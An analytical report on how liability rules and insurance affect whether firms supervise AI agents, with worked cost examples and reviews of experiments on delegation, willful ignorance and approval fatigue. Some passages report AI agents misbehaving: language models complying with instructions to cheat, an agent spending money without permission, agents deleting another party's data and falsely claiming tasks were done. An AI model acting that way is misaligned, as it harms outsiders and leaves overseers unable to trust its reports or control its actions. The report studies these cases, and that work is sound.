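Before an agent has harmed anyone, its deployer decides how closely to supervise it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to identify risks, test for them and build protections in advance. But a deployer has that incentive only if it expects to lose in court and have to pay. Under several of the rules described so far, a firm saves money by leaving its agent unsupervised.

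### The deployer's calculation

Economists usually start from a model that Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) and later work. The deployer chooses the supervision that minimises its total cost, which is the cost of supervising plus the liability it expects on average:

deployer's cost = *c* + *p* × *q* × *D*

The deployer's expected yearly cost is *c* + *p* × *q* × *D*, where *c* is the yearly cost of supervision, *p* is the chance of harm in a year, *q* is the chance that a claimant then proves the case, and *D* is what the deployer pays if so. The cost to society is *c* + *p* × *H*, where *H* is the harm itself. If every victim wins and recovers exactly *H*, the two costs are equal, and a deployer that minimises its own cost also minimises society's. Requiring proof of a mental element lowers *q*, and a deployer's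 lack of money lowers *D*.

Suppose the camera firm has grown, and a run of false warranties would now cost its buyers $1,000,000. An unsupervised agent has a 4% chance of causing this each year. For $10,000 a year, the firm could keep the conversations and pay someone to read a sample, which would cut the chance to 1%. The expected cost to society is $20,000 a year with supervision ($10,000 for the work plus 1% of $1,000,000) and $40,000 without it, so the firm ought to supervise. These figures and the rates of proof below are invented, and different ones would change the thresholds.

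### The penalty on looking

Now suppose the buyers can recover only by proving that the firm knew about the false warranties. They succeed 90% of the time if the firm has records, which supervision creates, and 10% of the time if it has none. Without supervision, the firm expects to pay $4,000 a year in liability (4% × 10% × $1,000,000). With supervision, it expects to pay $19,000, made up of $10,000 for supervision and $9,000 in liability (1% × 90% × $1,000,000). The firm therefore chooses not to supervise, and the expected total cost to society is $40,000 a year instead of $20,000.

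In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the American law professor Jennifer Arlen analysed how liability can discourage a company from policing its employees. Policing prevents some crimes but makes the authorities more likely to find out about the rest, and the added liability can outweigh the liability the company avoids through prevention. Arlen assumed that companies were liable whether or not their managers knew of the crime. A rule that requires knowledge makes the problem worse, because the company's records may then prove that it knew of the crime as well as that the crime happened.

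A 90% success rate for claimants is harsh on the supervised firm, because someone who reads a sample of conversations and misses the false ones does not know about them, and the records might help to show that. But supervision costs $10,000 and the unsupervised firm's whole expected liability is $4,000, so the firm would not supervise even if no claimant could use its records. That liability is low mainly because it is hard to prove that a firm knew about false statements in conversations it never read.

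Treating willful blindness as knowledge makes the unsupervised firm easier to sue. If proof against the firm succeeds with probability *w*, it expects to pay $40,000 × *w*. It will supervise once that amount exceeds $19,000, or when *w* is above 47.5%. Records substantially affect this threshold. If proof succeeded equally often against supervised and unsupervised firms, the threshold would fall to about 33%. If supervised firms never lost, it would be 25%.

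At 40%, the unsupervised firm expects to pay $16,000, which is still less than $19,000. But suppose it could buy a filter that blocked suspicious messages without recording them, for the same price and with the same effect on safety. Its total would then be $14,000, so it would buy the filter. The buyers would be safer, but nobody would learn what the blocked messages contained.

Companies already face this kind of pressure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that firms suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence.

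Since *w* will usually be small until buyers complain, the doctrine gives the firm little reason to supervise before then. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) would cover this earlier period by treating a company as negligent if it fails to invest in systems that would reveal its important legal risks. The company could not then defend itself by saying it had never looked for them.

### Recklessness and the trial run

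Under a recklessness rule, supervision does more to protect the firm. A firm that finds false warranties and holds back the messages has not disregarded the risk, and its records show a sensible response as well as awareness. If recklessness is proved against a firm that supervises only 10% of the time, that firm expects to pay $11,000 a year. It will then choose to supervise if recklessness would be proved against an unsupervised firm more than 27.5% of the time.

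But how often claimants can prove their case against a firm that doesn't supervise its agent depends on whether the firm ran a trial. Suppose they succeed 60% of the time if the firm saw the agent invent warranties in a trial and launched it anyway, and 10% of the time if the firm never tried the agent out. After a bad trial, the firm supervises, because supervision costs $11,000 a year and the firm would expect to pay $24,000 without it. If it skips both the trial and the supervision, it expects to pay $4,000. A firm that fears a bad result is therefore $7,000 a year better off without the trial, even if the trial is free.

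Under *Safeco*'s civil test, an obvious risk can be enough, which reduces this problem. If courts thought it obvious that a sales agent might invent warranties, and plaintiffs won 30% of cases against the firm that hadn't tested its agent, that firm would expect to pay $12,000 and would choose to supervise.

### Negligence and strict liability

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested deciding whether someone was negligent by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Here $10,000 of supervision prevents $30,000 of expected harm, so a firm that omits it is negligent. Supervision would also have prevented three out of four disasters, which is enough to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. If the buyers always win, a firm that doesn't supervise its agent expects to pay $40,000. A firm that does supervise pays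 only the $10,000, because it has been careful and owes nothing for the remaining harm.

Under strict liability, a firm that supervises its agent also pays for the disasters its supervision does not prevent. Its total cost is $20,000, compared with $40,000 without supervision, the same as society's costs. The firm supervises under either rule if the rule works perfectly.

| Rule | Unsupervised firm pays | Supervised firm pays | Does it supervise? |
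|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | $4,000 | $19,000 | No |
| Knowledge or willful blindness, with proof at 30% | $12,000 | $19,000 | No |
| Knowledge or willful blindness, with proof at 60% | $24,000 | $19,000 | Yes |
| Recklessness, no trial run | $4,000 | $11,000 | No |
| Recklessness, after a bad trial run | $24,000 | $11,000 | Yes |
| Negligence | $40,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability | $40,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
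| Strict liability, firm with only $200,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | No |

Strict liability removes arguments about what the firm knew, but a victim must still prove that this firm's agent did the damage. The camera buyers can prove it because they kept their messages. A company whose server was broken into by an unknown agent might not be able to, and the firm that deployed the agent might hold the only log. If victims of unsupervised agents won less than half their cases while victims of supervised agents won them all, the firm would again save money by not supervising its agents. Courts can draw inferences from the missing log. *Acting with AI* (2026), which defends fault-based liability, argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

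### Firms that cannot pay

The last row of the table illustrates what Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. A firm with $200,000 cannot lose $1,000,000, so its expected liability for an unsupervised agent is 4% of $200,000, or $8,000 a year. Supervision would cut that to $2,000 but cost $10,000. The firm therefore saves $4,000 a year by not supervising, and when a loss occurs, its buyers don't recover most of their money.

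In this example, strict liability leads a firm to supervise only if it has more than about $333,000 to lose. Under a perfectly enforced negligence rule, the threshold is $250,000, because supervision frees the firm from liability instead of only making a lawsuit less likely. So negligence also leads firms with between $250,000 and about $333,000 to lose to supervise, but neither rule leads firms with less than that to do so.

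Users of AI may also have little to lose for other reasons. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of a terrorist group, which damages are unlikely to deter because courts cannot reach enough of its assets. The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was hard to reach because nobody knew whom to serve with court papers.

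A rich company can also deliberately move its agent into a poor subsidiary. Suppose the subsidiary owns $50,000 and doesn't supervise the agent. Under strict liability the subsidiary expects to lose $2,000 a year, whereas the parent would have paid $20,000 to run the agent properly. The parent saves $18,000, far more than Philip Croshaw charged to act as a director. Under negligence it saves only $8,000, because a careful parent would have paid $10,000. Strict liability therefore gives companies more reason to use a shell company. The English decisions on Nuttall and Holland suggest that the person behind the shell may escape liability by acting only through it, although courts sometimes disregard a company that someone uses to evade a debt.

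### Personal penalties for officers

A penalty on the owner personally can restore the incentive to supervise, because the company's insolvency does not shield the owner from it. The firm with $200,000 will supervise only if failing to do so carries a further $4,000 of expected cost. Suppose the law punishes only officers who neglected to supervise. Since harm occurs in 4% of unsupervised years, the chance of conviction after harm multiplied by the penalty must exceed $100,000.

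If prosecutors won a conviction half the time, the penalty would have to be as bad for the owner as losing $200,000. A fine like John Park's $250 would make no difference. Three months in prison, the sentence the DeCosters received, might well be enough. But prosecutors have rarely used the responsible corporate officer doctrine, and if the chance of conviction were only 1%, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing $10 million. Few legislatures would want to impose punishments that severe to make up for rare prosecutions.

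Personal penalties can also produce too much supervision in a large company, where the officer risks prison but the shareholders pay for the checks. Suppose an officer could cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5% by spending another $30,000 of the company's money on checks. These would prevent only $5,000 of expected harm, but an officer who feared conviction might order them anyway. A clear defence for officers who took reasonable care would reduce this fear, as long as they could tell in advance how much care was enough.

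### Lower penalties for firms that report

To avoid discouraging companies from looking for wrongdoing, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that companies remain liable but receive a smaller penalty if they monitor their employees, report wrongdoing and cooperate with the authorities. American sentencing guidelines have applied a version of this to convicted companies since 1991.

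Reducing what a firm pays after reporting would not by itself change the camera firm's behaviour under the knowledge rule, because supervision would cost $10,000 and save at most $4,000 in liability. The penalty for firms that don't report must also go up. Suppose a firm that supervises and reports pays the buyers' actual losses, while any other firm pays six times those losses if someone proves its knowledge. The camera firm now expects to pay $20,000 if it supervises and $24,000 if it doesn't, so it supervises. It also reports any harm it finds, because paying $1,000,000 for certain is much better than a 90% chance of paying $6,000,000.

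The multiplier has to exceed five in this example because claimants rarely succeed without records. American courts might allow a multiplier of six, since the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the victim's compensation. But the scheme does not increase supervision by a firm with $200,000, which cannot pay even the ordinary damages.

The White House has so far offered more threats than rewards. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 its new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and said it would not tolerate delay. The task force did not specify the consequences. Such a threat can push a developer to disclose an incident it knows about, but it also gives developers another reason not to discover one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests making good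 behaviour easier through voluntary, anonymised reports to a government database that would provide the industry with useful analysis in return.

Some proposals go further and offer immunity. Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a scheme in which companies escape liability by adopting measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The effect depends on whether those measures reduce the risk. If a $2,000 certificate gave the camera firm immunity without requiring any supervision, the firm would pay for it and leave its buyers with $40,000 a year in expected losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes a similar objection to blanket immunity for firms that hold a certificate.

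### Insurance

Insurance pays victims when a deployer can't, and it can also reward supervision. Weil and colleagues, some of whom work for the Japanese insurer Aioi, compare this to car insurance, where careful drivers pay lower premiums. If an insurer charged the camera firm exactly its expected payout to victims, the premium under strict liability would be $10,000 with supervision and $40,000 without. The firm would then supervise, even if it had only $200,000 of its own.

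But a firm with $200,000 wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because the premium and the supervision together cost $20,000 a year, while going without both costs it $8,000. Weil and colleagues therefore recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. A legislature could require proof of insurance to run certain agents, as many countries do for cars, although uninsured agents would be much harder to find than uninsured cars, which can be identified by their number plates.

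The insurer also needs to know whether the firm supervises. If it charged every firm the same premium, each would save $10,000 by stopping supervision, and the premium would rise towards $40,000. An insurer that sets prices well will ask for settings and logs, so the firm will have a reason to keep the records that a knowledge rule gives it a reason to avoid. After an accident, however, the insurer wants the claim to fail, because it has to pay if the claim succeeds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer to limit liability through lawyers rather than safety engineers.

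Insurers also rely on accidents being mostly independent. If 1,000 supervised firms each have a 1% chance of a million-dollar loss each year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. But many of these firms may run agents built on the same model. If one flaw causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in 100. Weil and colleagues raise this possibility of correlated failures and say the worst AI disasters may be too large to insure.

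For those disasters they propose expanding punitive damages, including after near misses. Suppose about one in a thousand small accidents of a certain kind becomes a $10 billion disaster. A court that could never collect $10 billion could instead add about $10 million in punitive damages for each small accident, which would give a large developer a reason to prevent them. But judges would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. And if the small accident had caused only $100,000 of harm, the punitive damages would be a hundred times the compensation, far more than the Supreme Court usually accepts.

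### Too much caution and too few agents

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) warns that relying only on liability may make providers of AI legal services too cautious. They might avoid new methods for fear that departing from accepted practice will expose them to claims. This would be a loss to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

That fear fits negligence better than strict liability, because a strict rule makes the provider pay whether or not it followed accepted practice. Suppose the camera firm could spend a further $6,000 on checks that cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%. The checks would cost more than the $5,000 of expected harm they would prevent. Under strict liability, the firm would not buy them, because they would save it only $5,000 in expected damages. Under negligence, if it thought a court was 70% likely to find its existing supervision inadequate, it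 would buy them, because they would save it $7,000 in expected damages. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) identifies a related danger that large developers may decide not to build specialised agents if those agents are held to a higher standard of care than general ones.

Strict liability is more likely than negligence to reduce the number of agents in use, which is sometimes good. Suppose the agent earns the camera firm $15,000 a year before the costs of supervision and harm. Under negligence, a careful firm makes $5,000 after paying for supervision and keeps the agent running, although society loses $5,000 once the remaining harm is counted. Under strict liability, the firm would bear that $5,000 loss itself, so it stops using the agent. Shavell considered this effect on the amount of an activity an important advantage of strict liability.

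The advantage disappears if other people get much of the benefit. Suppose the buyers gain $8,000 a year in convenience from quick answers at night and do not pay for it. The agent now produces a net benefit of $3,000 a year, but strict liability still leads the firm to give it up. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, counts benefits to outsiders among the few features of AI that may call for adjustments to ordinary liability rules. A subsidy could persuade the firm to keep the agent without weakening anyone's claim for compensation, but a government would have to be willing to pay for it.

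The comparison with human employees favours strict liability. Under negligence, a careful firm that replaced its salesman with an equally risky agent would save $10,000 a year in expected liability, because it would no longer be vicariously liable for his lies.

### The CLAIM Act and the case for strict liability

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wants creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", but he thinks existing liability laws would do this better than new rules. Those laws mostly require proof of fault or of a defect, so he and Trahan differ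 considerably on when developers should be liable.

The draft is aimed at developers and affects supervision by deployers only indirectly. If the developer paid for all the harm and the camera firm paid nothing, the firm would save $10,000 by not supervising. But an unsupervised customer would cost the developer $30,000 a year more in liability than a supervised one. The developer could charge that much extra for switching approvals off, and the firm would then choose supervision at $10,000. This works if the developer can see how its customers run the agent, as it often can when the agent runs on the developer's servers. It would not have worked on the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh, because that operator ran free software on a personal computer.

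The AI LEAD Act, another proposal in Congress, would make a deployer liable if it substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it, according to a summary from the US Senate Judiciary Committee. A camera owner who only uses an approval switch supplied by the developer has probably done neither. According to Stone's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the deployer could also ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer is available and solvent. This rule protects victims if the developer is bankrupt, but it gives the owner little reason to supervise the system while the developer is solvent.

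Developers may also try to pass the liability back. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, says developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model. Its model bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm on those who develop and release the most powerful systems. Under such a law, the buyers could still sue the developer despite any contract between the developer and the camera firm. But if the camera firm has promised to reimburse the developer, the firm may go bankrupt because of a flaw it could not have found.

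Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues for strict liability because it would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues from AI. The Future of Life Institute emphasises that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that AI can be too complex for anyone to work out who was careless. Paul Ohm urged strict liability for developers at the September Senate hearing. Weil and colleagues want it only for some harms and might ease the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

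Some harm also occurs despite care. Haykel recounts how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs in 2025 without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against this kind of purchase. It seems fairer for a business that profits from the agent to bear such losses than for a stranger harmed by it.

Defenders of fault-based liability accept that victims struggle to prove their cases but doubt that this justifies abandoning negligence. Herbosch argues that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that courts have dealt with similar problems before. Courts have found ways to decide medical malpractice cases, for example, even when nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have saved the patient. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) suggests that negligence, possibly combined with vicarious liability,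 may suit agents better as they become more autonomous and more like services. It points to negligent supervision, which concerns how well someone monitored an agent and so directly addresses what the camera owner did wrong.

Other deployers can also learn from a negligence judgment what precautions they should take. If a court finds the camera firm careless for never sampling its conversations, other firms learn to sample theirs. They may not learn this from a strict liability judgment. As negligence judgments accumulate, the rule should become easier to apply. Krook also expects negligence to become more relevant to users as the dangers of agents become better known.

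The defenders' case is strong where courts can find out what the deployer did and the remaining risk is small. It is weaker where the deployer controls the evidence or where agents do a lot of harm despite good supervision. The camera firm is in between, because its false warranties are easy to prove but the quality of its supervision may not be. For compensation, strict liability with compulsory insurance seems better for such a firm, provided that the insurance is affordable and somebody enforces the requirement to buy it. This conclusion doesn't apply to prison sentences, because imprisoning a careful owner would be unjust however much it improved supervision.

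Much would depend on how a legislature drafted the strict liability rule. *Law Proofing the Future* explains that American law adopted strict liability for defective products partly because negligence was hard to prove, then gradually moved back toward negligence. For defects in design or warnings, claimants now usually have to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design or given an adequate warning. A law that made developers strictly liable only for "defective" agents could also move back toward negligence, with experts arguing about whether better training would have prevented the false warranties.

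Congress may also choose a fault-based rule and prevent states from adopting a different one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override could stop states from adopting strict liability for AI and might also displace California's AB 316.

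## What is known about how people and firms respond

The calculations in the previous section assume a deployer who estimates every cost correctly and cares only about money. *Unpacking Negligence Liability* (2016), which reports a laboratory experiment, notes that standard theory makes the same assumption about anyone facing liability. In practice, owners stop paying attention to software that has worked so far, and some prefer not to know what it does.

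Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a liability rule changes how closely people supervise AI agents. Researchers have studied several parts of the problem separately, mostly in experiments with small stakes and in surveys of software developers.

### Asking for cheating without saying so

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues showed Americans ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each spot they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

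| How the participant reported | Share who were honest | Choices that counted as honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 95% | Reporting every roll correctly |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% | Rules that matched every roll |
| Picked example data for the program to learn from | About 50% | One of three data sets |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | One of seven settings |

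The results were nearly identical in a first experiment with 597 people and in a second with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make people feel less guilty about cheating, because they can turn a dial towards profit without telling the agent to lie. The camera firm's owner, who told an agent to sell at good prices, was in a similar position.

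The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because someone who set the dial at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. The effect remained when Köbis and colleagues compared the amounts reported instead, so vague goals seem to increase cheating, but it is hard to say by how much.

Most deployers type their instructions in ordinary language, and the difference between machines and people was much smaller for instructions of that kind. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die game, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between a human and a language model as the recipient. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, participants on average wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of the income and machines to declare 82.9%.

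The agents themselves differed much more. When told to cheat fully, humans complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although they lost money by refusing. The language models complied about 60% of the time in the tax game and 95% in the die game. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so current rates may be quite different. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban at the end of the user's own instructions. A camera owner could add one, such as "never promise a warranty", in a minute.

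The stakes in the experiments were pennies, and no one faced punishment. The results show what people do when only their conscience restrains them, so they can't show how much the risk of a lawsuit would add to that restraint. They also concern people willing to cheat, whereas many careless deployers would prefer an agent that told the truth.

### Shifting the blame to a delegate

Delegation can also protect people from punishment. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put participants in groups of four. One player could split the money equally, take most of it for himself and a second player, or let the second player choose between those splits. When the second player chose the unfair split, the other two mostly punished the second player and largely spared the one who had delegated. More people delegated when the other two could punish than when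 they could not.

An AI agent may protect its deployer from punishment even better than a human agent would. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found in a laboratory experiment that people avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. But an earlier version of the paper (2021) reported that the participants who delegated did not exploit this leniency. Perhaps they did not expect it, in which case deployers might learn to exploit it after a few well-publicised cases.

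*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could give up some of their own pay to punish people who had acted selfishly after receiving advice. Participants punished less when the advice had been selfish, whether it came from an AI or a human. However, they considered human advisers more responsible than AI ones.

The two experiments may not conflict, because someone who takes a machine's advice still makes the decision, while someone who delegates can say that the machine made it. The punishers in all these games were free to follow their feelings. A judge applying vicarious liability has little freedom to do that, but jurors have more when they decide who was at fault.

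### Jurors and the agent's share of the blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans with university degrees as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four cases. In one case, a restaurant owner who shares a server with an electronics seller gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The system deletes the seller's records to free up space. The restaurant owner is the deployer as this report uses the term, but Nguyen and colleagues call him the user and use "deployer" for the company that built the system.

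The jurors assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the user, the developer and the AI system. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the system in at least one case. They then learned that a system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, the developer did not take over all of the system's share. At least part of it went to the user but not the victim in 31 answers, to the victim but not the user in 23, and to both in 17. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one juror had put 15% on the system. Without the system, this juror raised the author's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, and lowered the developer's from 40% to 30%.

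Some of this movement is arithmetic, because everyone's percentage rises if a juror divides the system's share among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. Compared with that proportional split, 26 of 95 answers shifted fault away from the developer. Whether the developer should take on the system's whole share is also debatable. The restaurant owner had not told the system that the server held someone else's data, so a juror could sensibly increase his share.

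Blaming the agent before a jury therefore looks like a poor strategy for a deployer. In about half of the answers that blamed the system, the user's share of the fault rose once the system was excluded. Victims have more reason to worry, since their share of the fault rose in 40 of the 97 answers, and under most American rules that reduces their compensation. Jurors can still blame the agent on their own, even though California's AB 316 stops defendants from doing so.

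Nguyen and colleagues wrote all four cases so that the victim had contributed to the harm, which made it easy to shift fault to the victim. The camera buyers, by contrast, had done nothing comparable. The mock jurors also decided alone, without lawyers or witnesses, and real jurors might persuade each other not to shift fault this way.

### Declining free information

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, reports the best-known experiment on avoiding knowledge. Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the stranger's payoffs had a 50% chance of being swapped, in which case taking $6 would also be better for the stranger. Participants could click to find out for free, but 44% did not. When the payoffs had not been swapped, most participants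 took the $6.

Linh Vu and colleagues' meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) combined experiments of this kind with 6,531 participants in total. When given the option, about 40% declined free information about how their choice would affect someone else. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could decline the information than when everyone received it automatically. People who chose to see the information were more generous than people who received it automatically, which suggests that some of those who avoid information would have been selfish anyway.

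Ignorance also seems to work as an excuse. In a 2014 experiment by Bartling, Weber and Florian Engl, observers punished people less for an unfair outcome when those people had not looked at the consequences of their choice than when they had chosen the outcome knowingly.

This supports the fear behind the willful blindness doctrine, that many people will avoid knowledge if doing so lets them escape blame. Yet most of these participants would probably fall outside the American version of the doctrine. A 50% chance of harm is hardly the "high probability" that *Global-Tech* requires, and not pressing a button barely counts as a deliberate action. The English version fits their conduct better on the second point because it covers a decision not to ask.

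The share of deployers who choose not to look could be higher or lower than 40%. Participants could look with one click, while an agent's records take hours to read, and ignorance would presumably be more common when looking takes more effort. But a shop owner has a reputation to protect and customers who complain, while the participants dealt with anonymous strangers they would never hear from again.

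### Clicking "approve"

Much of the data on how people supervise AI agents comes from Anthropic, which sells an agent itself. Its *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervised the agent but had switched from approving each action to intervening when necessary.

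That is plausible for the user's own work, but less relevant to protecting outsiders. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the most common reason people interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A camera owner who interrupted for reasons like these could still miss every false warranty.

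People who have an AI agent ask for permission don't necessarily read its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users were reading them. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. One request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

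The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so owners might do better with their own data. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from another researcher, Yan. In that experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and most of the actions that went too far had explicit human approval.

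*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain secrets, without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% still did so. Only 20% of all respondents reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

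In the survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more without close review, in ways the adjustment missed, and all the respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior. But knowing about the risk hurts these developers in court, because it brings them closer to recklessness.

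There is some evidence that people supervise more when more is at stake. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of an action. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar pattern, and quotes a participant who started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Liability raises the stakes for deployers, so it should have some effect on supervision, at least among those who know about it.

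However, more supervision may not be much more effective. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading a record of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A clearer display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Supervisors also cannot rely on asking the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers test a group of agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

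Almost all of this evidence comes from programmers. They know more about computers than a camera seller does, but they often have a harder time spotting a problem, because a destructive command can look much like a harmless one, while the seller only has to recognise a warranty that the firm doesn't offer. Sellers reading sales messages would probably lose attention in much the same way, but it can't be assumed that they would miss 86% of the false ones.

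### Companies and their officers

The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried something like the lower penalties that Arlen and Kraakman proposed. Since 1995 it has reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Some states have given such companies immunity.

*Coerced Confessions* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity, and also if they had recently been inspected or faced other enforcement. That fits the prediction that leniency works best alongside a credible threat. However, *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were typically less serious than those regulators found, and that many concerned paperwork.

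Studies also disagree about whether the companies became cleaner. In 2011 Toffel and Short reported that facilities which disclosed violations and promised to police themselves went on to comply better. That year Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford studied factories in Michigan, a state with an immunity law, and found no significant long-run effect of self-audits on compliance with hazardous waste rules. Companies choose whether to audit and disclose, so it is hard to separate the effects of those choices from existing differences between companies.

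The result about inspections seems the most useful for AI agents. An inspector may visit a factory that hides a leak, but nobody inspects a camera shop's AI sales agent, so immunity would probably achieve less for such agents.

Some of the best evidence on personal liability is from nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers could lose their own wealth if the bank failed. New marital property laws protected a wife's assets from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law passed. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared the two groups in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The managers had not timed their weddings around bank regulation, which makes it unusually easy to attribute these differences to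 liability.

Modern evidence on directors is less clear. In 2001 Nevada excused directors and officers from most personal liability. Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust (2014) found that companies incorporated there lost value afterwards, but Ofer Eldar (2018) found no general harm and some signs that small companies benefited. Share values are also a poor measure of how closely boards supervise.

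Directors may respond weakly because they rarely pay from their own pockets. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, reported only 13 cases since 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid personally. In other cases, insurance or the company covered the bill. The New England bankers had no such protection, and neither does a sole trader who runs an uninsured sales agent.

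### Testing a liability rule on supervision

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2014), by Vera Angelova and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment fairly close to this question. Participants played firms that could pay for safety measures to make an accident less likely. Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both produced more safety than no liability. But participants bought far more safety without liability than the theory predicted, so adding liability changed less than expected. If deployers behave similarly, some would keep supervising their agents under a weak knowledge rule, and a strong rule would achieve less than the previous section's table implies.

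The closest work on AI is theoretical. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, model a manufacturer that decides how many situations its system can handle alone, and an inattentive human who uses it. They work out how a legislature should divide liability between the two, but do not observe how people or firms behave.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could repeat Anthropic's experiment, telling some testers that they will lose their bonus if a dangerous command gets through, and others that they will lose it only if there is proof that they noticed the command. If the second group read fewer requests, that would be direct evidence that penalizing people only for what they notice discourages them from looking. The researchers should also let testers restrict the agent's permissions beforehand, because liability may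 well affect that one-time choice more than it affects their attention to the fiftieth request. If so, courts would do better to judge deployers on how they set up the agent than on each approval.

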